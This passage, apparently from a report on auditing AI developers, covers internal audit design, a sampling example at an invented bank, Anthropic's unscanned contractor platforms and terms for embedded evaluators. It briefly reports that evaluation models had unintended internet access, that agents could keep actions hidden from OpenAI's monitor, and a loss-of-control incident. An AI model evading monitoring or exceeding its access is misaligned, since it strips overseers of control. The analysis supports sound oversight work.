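Validators get their work from the inventory, so they are unlikely to spot a system that nobody entered in it. The finance department compiles its payment records for other reasons, so an auditor can use them as a separate list to check the inventory against.

### The charter, the reporting line and the standards

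Internal auditors get their authority from a charter, which sets out what they may examine, which records they can demand and whom they answer to. The bank's charter should explicitly list the second line's files among those records. Otherwise the chief risk officer could argue that auditors are not entitled to read the validators' notes.

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards took effect in January 2025. Under them, the board approves the internal audit charter and authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. The head of internal audit must confirm to the board at least once a year that the audit team is independent, and an outside assessor must review the team at least every five years. The standards are not law, but any company can adopt them.

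The chief executive often still approves the head of audit's expenses and holidays. That does little harm if the board's audit committee controls the head's pay, budget and job. The board should also decide what gets audited. In the arrangement Gomez and colleagues describe, the head of audit proposes a plan based on the organisation's main risks, and the board approves it. An executive who wants the refund agent left out of the plan would then have to persuade the directors.

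### Choosing the scope, staff, timing and access

Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models) should have internal auditors. As Gomez and colleagues summarise his case, auditors could examine risks in how a company is run, which tests of individual models do not cover. He also warned that audits could clash with release schedules, that they need people with highly specialised knowledge, and that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

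Gomez and colleagues start from these difficulties and work through four choices, beginning with what the auditors should examine.

| Level | What auditors might test | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether filters block harmful answers when someone attacks them | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether access limits, logs and monitoring work in live use | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
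| Governance | Whether release gates, escalation and board oversight work | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Whether the levels fit together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but new attacks soon make the results out of date, and a model that behaves well can still be stolen. Audits of systems and governance cover more risks and stay valid for longer. The ratings are broad judgements. For example, a company with disorganised logs might find a system audit the most expensive of the three.

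The company must also decide who does the audit. Its own auditors know the organisation and keep confidential material inside it, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but more confidential material leaves the company. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee as head of audit and using outside specialists for technical questions. The head can then give each specialist only the material needed for one task.

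More frequent audits keep the results current but take more of the engineers' and safety teams' time. The options range from annual to continuous auditing, with quick one-off reviews when something changes. It makes sense to audit the levels at different intervals because they go out of date at different speeds. The bank could audit its release gates once a year, its logs and access limits every quarter, and the agent's filters whenever the vendor replaces the language model.

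Deciding how much access to give auditors is the hardest choice for a developer with valuable secrets. Auditors can use policies and organisation charts to learn how the company is supposed to work, but they need interviews, incident records and test results to learn what people actually do. Technical access to logs and code gives the best evidence and creates the greatest security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting that risk with measures such as tiers of access, time limits and a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining sensitive material. These precautions are reasonable as long as the company doesn't use them to choose the auditors' evidence. If the auditors ask for a log and don't get it, they should report the refusal to the audit committee.

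### Auditing the bank's register

Suppose that, a year after the launch, the register contains 60 closed findings, graded critical or high, from across the bank's AI systems. An auditor picks 25 with a random-number generator, because the owners would probably offer their tidiest files if they made the selection. In 4 of the 25, the auditor finds no evidence that anyone retested the repair.

This proves that the second line closed at least four serious findings without the evidence the bank requires. It also gives an estimate for the whole register. Four out of 25 is 16%, and 16% of 60 is about ten. To see how far off that estimate could be, suppose that *K* of the 60 files lack evidence. The chance that exactly *x* of them appear in the sample is:

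C(*K*, *x*) × C(60 − *K*, 25 − *x*) / C(60, 25)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *K* were 20, the chance of finding four or fewer would be about 1.5%, so the true number is unlikely to be that high. A 95% interval calculated this way runs from 4 to 19.

A clean sample would also have left some doubt. If five of the 60 files lacked evidence, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

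The four faults with missing evidence may have been fixed, since a red teamer may have retested a repair and forgotten to file the log. The other 21 repairs may have failed despite their logs, because a log can record a weak test. The sample also excludes any finding that someone regraded as medium shortly before closing it.

The auditor should first ask for the four repairs to be retested by people who had no part in making or closing them. If one of the four is critical, the bank's rules require the affected function to stay off until its repair passes, so the auditor should alert the chief risk officer that day, before writing a report.

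The auditor should then read the remaining 35 files, because a list of every bad file is more useful than a more precise estimate of how many there are. At two hours each, this takes about nine working days. Repeating five of the retests that do have logs would also help show whether those retests were sound.

All these tests start from the register, so they can't reveal a finding that nobody entered. To check for missing findings, the auditor can take 20 successful attacks from the red team's logs and look for each one in the register.

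Suppose the auditor finds five more bad files, making nine in all, and one of the nine repairs turns out to have failed. Seven of the nine findings were closed in the six weeks before a large launch, when one reviewer was doing the work of two. The audit committee should get about a page explaining that the second line closed nine of 60 serious findings without proof, that one fault was still live and for how long, why this probably happened, and who will fix it by what date. The chief risk officer gets the individual files.

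Since this finding is against the second line, the chief risk officer should own it, but the head of internal audit should grade it. The auditors should check the repair themselves.

### The filters that did not run

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described a much larger failure of coverage. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers, which are filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, these filters did not check any conversations on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

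About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

The fault was in a flag, a software setting intended only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so the usual records would have shown nothing wrong. Staff could find harmful conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

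Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people had sent on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red teaming and 62 from other use. Staff read all 62, as well as 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

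That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red teamer. That person's questions would have looked like red teaming. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, and 34 of the 378 were real misuse, the sample would still have contained no misuse about 5% of the time, and reading the other 348 would not have taken long.

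Neither The Next Web nor thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how Anthropic noticed the gap or exactly how it was fixed. This matters because a routine check that worked late would be more reassuring than a lucky discovery. In a separate incident on the same platforms, Anthropic learned from an outsider's tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, they could reach one of those models, Mythos Preview, with no biological classifiers in place to block responses. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

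### Which line should have caught it

The engineers in the first line had the earliest chance to catch the problem. They could have left the logging on when they turned off the blocking, or sent a harmful test request from a contractor's account. One request would have been enough, because the filter was off for all of this traffic.

The second line arguably had the clearest duty, because someone there should approve every exemption from a safety filter and give it an expiry date. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and has since admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It originally rated the risk its models posed that month as very low and now rates it as low. A reviewer of the February report could have asked for a list of every way people reach the models, and for proof that the filters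 ran on each one.

Internal auditors could have caught what both lines missed, without knowing any biology, provided they did not plan their work from the same incomplete list. The company was presumably paying its vendors for the contractors' work, so an auditor who started from the invoices would have learned that the platforms existed. The auditor could then have compared the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifiers had scanned. This would have shown that the classifiers had scanned nothing on those platforms, which a company-wide total might have hidden.

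The report contains other examples of controls that people wrongly assumed were working. As thezvi recounts, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Models also had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, which Anthropic discovered only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic takes the classifier gap as a sign that similar, undiscovered problems are more likely. It deserves credit for publishing this, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Other developers may have similar gaps that they have not found or disclosed.

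### How far AI developers have internal auditors

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

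The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas people are still inventing some methods for analysing AI risk. If so, developers could set up internal audit without waiting for better science.

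The scores measure only what companies promise in one document, and a company may do more or less than that. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, for example, so a company with a zero may well have auditors who examine its accounts but have no stated role in AI safety. The researchers did the study at SaferAI and adapted their criteria from a framework that three of them had helped write, so a different group might have weighted the criteria differently. But their main result does not depend on fine distinctions, because a zero for internal audit is hard to dispute if the policy never mentions it.

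The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, may push them further. Under Commitment 8, each signatory must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company's processes for managing systemic risks are adequate. Systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, the company must define and document this responsibility, and the board must receive the results. The Code lets the company use employees, outsiders or both for this work. A director at a signatory can therefore ask who provides this assurance and when they last reported.

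Anthropic has done some similar work on itself. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. It had also left basic techniques out of some evaluations and had not designed others to show the required safety margin. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

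A longer interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic used the three days to improve the tests. But the same company wrote the rule, missed the deadline, judged the breach harmless and relaxed the rule. An internal audit team, having no stake in the deadline, would have reported the breach to the board before management proposed changing the rule.

More recent changes at Anthropic have mostly strengthened outside oversight. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews of risk reports, though it did not request one for the August report. For that report, Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether a draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model judged the draft largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full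 record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway, saying it would have addressed some of them in more detail with more time.

The model's wide access and speed make it a promising tool for auditors, who could use it to search far more records than people can read. But it can't replace an audit team. It was reviewing an assessment of Anthropic's own models, including itself, and had no way to require a change.

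### Skill, delay and paperwork

The common objection that auditors don't understand AI is serious for audits of models, which need specialists whom every developer wants to hire. It matters less for audits of systems, because people who have audited access controls and logs elsewhere can use the same skills. For example, comparing the traffic on a platform with the traffic that a filter scanned is ordinary audit work. For work that needs AI expertise, the head of audit can hire an outside specialist, preferably one whom the audit committee approves, so that management can't pick someone undemanding.

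Audits of models can delay releases, and engineers may also complain that audits in general slow them down, but audits of systems and governance mostly happen separately from launches. At the bank, one auditor would need about three weeks to read all 60 files, without delaying any release. Some checks, such as comparing traffic with classifier records, can run automatically every day once engineers have set them up.

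The complaint that audits reward paperwork is harder to answer. If auditors check only that a retest log exists, staff will make sure there is one. After the audit of the register, the quickest way to fix the nine incomplete files would be to write up the retests from memory. Auditors can check when each log was created, but they can be confident that a repair works only if someone tests it again. Retesting takes longer and needs technical skill that auditors often lack. The bank would probably learn more from repeating five tests than from checking another 50 files, so it should spend more of its audit budget on repeating tests, even if the audit then covers fewer findings.

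Some companies have no good internal answer to Schuett's worry about independence. Reporting to the board protects auditors from the chief executive only if the board can overrule the chief executive. If a founder controls the board, the founder in effect approves the audit plan and decides whether the head of audit keeps the job.

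## When outside evaluators and auditors are brought in

A company whose founder controls the board can bring in outsiders whose jobs the founder does not control. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

### What outsiders add and what they lack

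At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The invented bank's validators and auditors have a milder form of the same problem, because their employer wants its refund agent to succeed. A consultant who has tested similar agents at five other banks would know attacks that the bank's staff have never seen, and would not depend on the bank for promotion.

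Outsiders can also refuse to give an opinion, which is hard for an employee to do. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue goals of their own, reports in *Scheming research* that it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Outside evaluators know less about the system than insiders do, and they usually have less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. They add that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

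The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The three had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

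The timing of outside evaluation also matters. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found cases where the partners' own test setups let OpenAI's models act beyond the intended boundaries. Thieves also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents of its own that month, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information.

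### Terms to settle before the work starts

An outside evaluator has the most leverage before signing a contract, because the company can't yet announce that an independent expert is checking its work. The bank could agree the following terms with a consultant who will assess the refund agent.

| Term | What to settle | The bank's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which claims the outsider tests, and who may widen the work | Refund decisions and payments. The consultant may follow a fault into any connected system |
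| Access | Which records, code and versions | Everything the validators can see, on the bank's laptops |
| Interviews | Whom the outsider may question, and who listens | Any employee, without a manager present |
| Payment | Who pays, how much and when | A fixed $50,000 from the board's budget, whatever the findings |
| Other business | Which ties rule an assessor out | No other work for the bank for a year before and two years after |
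| Publication | Who receives the report and who can stop it | The full report goes to the board's risk committee. The consultant may publish a summary after 90 days |
| Redaction | What the company may remove | Customers' data and working attacks, with every cut marked |
| Response | What the company must do about findings | A written answer to each within 20 working days, and a paid retest |

A fixed fee removes only the most direct conflict of interest. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, one AI developer said it had sometimes paid private consultants but never made payment conditional on their findings. The consultants may still have hoped for another contract. Suppose the bank's consultant belongs to a firm that earns $2 million a year from the bank's other projects. If a harsh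 report raises the chance of losing that work by five percentage points, it costs the firm $100,000 on average, twice the fee for the assessment. The clause on other business therefore matters more than the one on payment.

AI companies have loosened their control over what evaluators publish, though unevenly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies and nobody formally expected the results to affect deployment. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the summary.

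The next project had stricter terms in one respect. For three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had a researcher look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, handles this better by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

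The same project shows why the bank should pay for a retest. The evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The AI Security Institute was in a similar position with GPT-5.5.

Readers of an outside assessment also need to know these terms. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveys 28 earlier works on AI evaluations, proposes that every report disclose who the auditors are, what they examined, how they examined it, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the result.

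### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

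Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. METR also keeps the six apart from its other staff, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on different projects can't see their material.

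METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These are good terms, and METR got them only after a dispute. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Even narrow categories can cover a lot, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report showed.

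Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one, which carries the most rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The evaluator's tier therefore matters when a report says that "an outside evaluator" has examined Claude.

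### OpenAI's four assessors

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower, and each covers a different question. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

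METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The two have agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, another research organisation, will judge whether OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after training are good enough. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help researchers correct unwanted behaviour.

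| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | The other three at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert misbehaviour | METR: one training run. Transluce: tests after training. Goodfire: the insides of models |
| Time | No end date announced | Four months | Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
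| Records | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with three exceptions | Code, data and model versions, for agreed models, periods and questions | Selected models and records. Goodfire has "deep access" |
| Staff | May speak as they would to a colleague | People OpenAI has approved. Apollo can ask for others | Transluce: approved researchers |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports with independent conclusions | Transluce: nothing on models used only internally. Goodfire: some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
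| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute | Confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Depends on the agreement |

A useful protection in its agreement lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer check. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that OpenAI can still limit which supporting evidence becomes public, so other researchers may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

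The rule on interviews is more troubling. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects readers from unverified claims, but it can also keep out the most valuable interview evidence, which is what an employee knows that no document records and the company would rather not confirm.

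### Whether six people can cover a laboratory

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss whatever it doesn't reach. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it calls the comparison imperfect. Krell notes that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

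There is another difference. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to act, whereas METR can only publish its views.

Krell is right that six people can't read everything. Anthropic's biological filters failed to check about 133 million exchanges in the contractors' conversations. Six people reading 200 each a day would need more than 400 years to get through them. But they could read a random sample of 3,000 in two and a half days, and the first few would show that the filters had left no record of checking them.

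The sample would be much worse at finding rare misuse. If 3,000 exchanges contained no misuse, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the misuse rate at 0.1%, which still allows 133,000 harmful exchanges. A small team can therefore do valuable work if it concentrates on whether controls run everywhere they should and can draw samples from all of the company's records. It should not vouch for the absence of something rare that somebody has tried to hide. Access to a complete list of the company's systems would probably help the team more than extra staff would.

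### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Sam Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff may be reluctant to make that contact after OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues, who were accused of mishandling sensitive information.

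OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

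These replies show that the agreements could produce useful evidence, but they don't show that OpenAI kept its promise. An employee studying the same risks would not need to agree in advance on which months of records to read. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

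Starting with limited pilots is still defensible, because OpenAI had just suffered several security failures and giving dozens of outsiders unrestricted access could have caused another. But OpenAI could have said in November that the pilots fell short of the September promise and set a date for wider access.

### When the assessor has other business with the company

Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to reconcile with its plans for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, because Accenture also does business with Anthropic. Faculty's work would include evaluating models, attacking them and assessing whether they behave as intended. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000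 Accenture staff to use it.

A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, which gives Faculty's parent company an interest in the result even if Faculty's testers are entirely honest. Anthropic has not directly addressed this conflict in its public comments. It told Reuters that its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Those limits reduce how much Faculty can see but do not remove Accenture's interest in the result.

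Anthropic could use Faculty as an extra red team and have its own staff check the findings. A reproducible attack is good evidence no matter who found it. A favourable overall assessment from Faculty deserves much less weight, and Anthropic should not present it as independent.

OpenAI's assessors have commercial interests of their own. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve the models, so its work is closer to first-line engineering than to an audit. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research offers a tool called Watcher that monitors coding agents, so Apollo could benefit from finding OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

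METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is better able to refuse bad terms. Most small evaluators can't afford to turn down a large developer.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence of how much these conflicts matter. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

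Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In the control group of 240, the old system continued. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made these changes for two years:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
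- They had other technical staff repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the air). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as would be expected if the auditors had decided on the result in advance.

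Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, which is strong evidence that the rules made the difference, rather than the auditors' skill or character. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

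The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and central payment alone. Auditors who know that someone may repeat their measurements have a good reason to be honest even if the client pays them. A developer that adopted central payment without the repeat checks might see a smaller effect.

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest, because developers choose them and can decline to renew an agreement. But their findings are harder to check. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings, whereas two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer. Gujarat's factories also faced a legal limit on emissions and a regulator with the power to punish them, so an honest report had consequences.

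Random assignment would also be difficult, because few organisations can do this work and they specialise. Assigning SecureBio to examine a model's internals, or Goodfire to judge its knowledge of viruses, would waste their expertise. A more practical version would have developers pay into a common fund, which would choose at random among the organisations qualified for each task. Where only one is qualified, the fund could still set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract.

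Repeat checks need no such fund and could begin at once. Suppose an evaluator reports 100 test results and has skewed ten of them in the developer's favour. If a second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that they include at least one of the ten. The second team would also notice careless mistakes.

### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, where it says it "agreed to independent assessments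 of our safety controls". But OpenAI chose the assessors, negotiated what each would examine and kept some control over what the public will see, so the accord leaves in place the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would be mandatory, unlike OpenAI's pilots, which last weeks or months and which the company need not renew. But Gujarat's audits were mandatory too, and auditors still reported most of the factories over the particulate limit as compliant. An annual audit will be much more useful if the developer does not control the auditor's next contract and a regulator receives the full report.

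The 2025 version of California's AB 1405, which did not become law that year, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by other state laws. It would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct. The bill would not itself have required any audits, and the audited company would still have chosen its auditor and received the report. Enrolment and public reports could help to remove bad auditors, but they would do little to help a good auditor who fears losing a client.

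SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which body. Certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. The bodies would have reported each year to the attorney general and the legislature. Competition between the bodies might have improved their methods, but developers would have had a reason to pick the most lenient one, so the attorney general would have needed to repeat some of the bodies' checks.

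California's existing law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by disclosing that none took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals mainly with safety plans and incident reporting. An early version of the bill required a yearly outside audit, but the final law does not.

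*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a system built on private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for the necessary technical expertise and speed. A government could still choose the auditor, hold the fee and read the report without knowing how to test a model.

It could also use its legal powers when a company will not cooperate. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over messages that Apollo has no right to read, though usually long after a release.

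Federal law could still override the states' rules. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state AI law. If Congress passed such a bill without its own audit requirement, it could void a state's requirement before the first audit took place.
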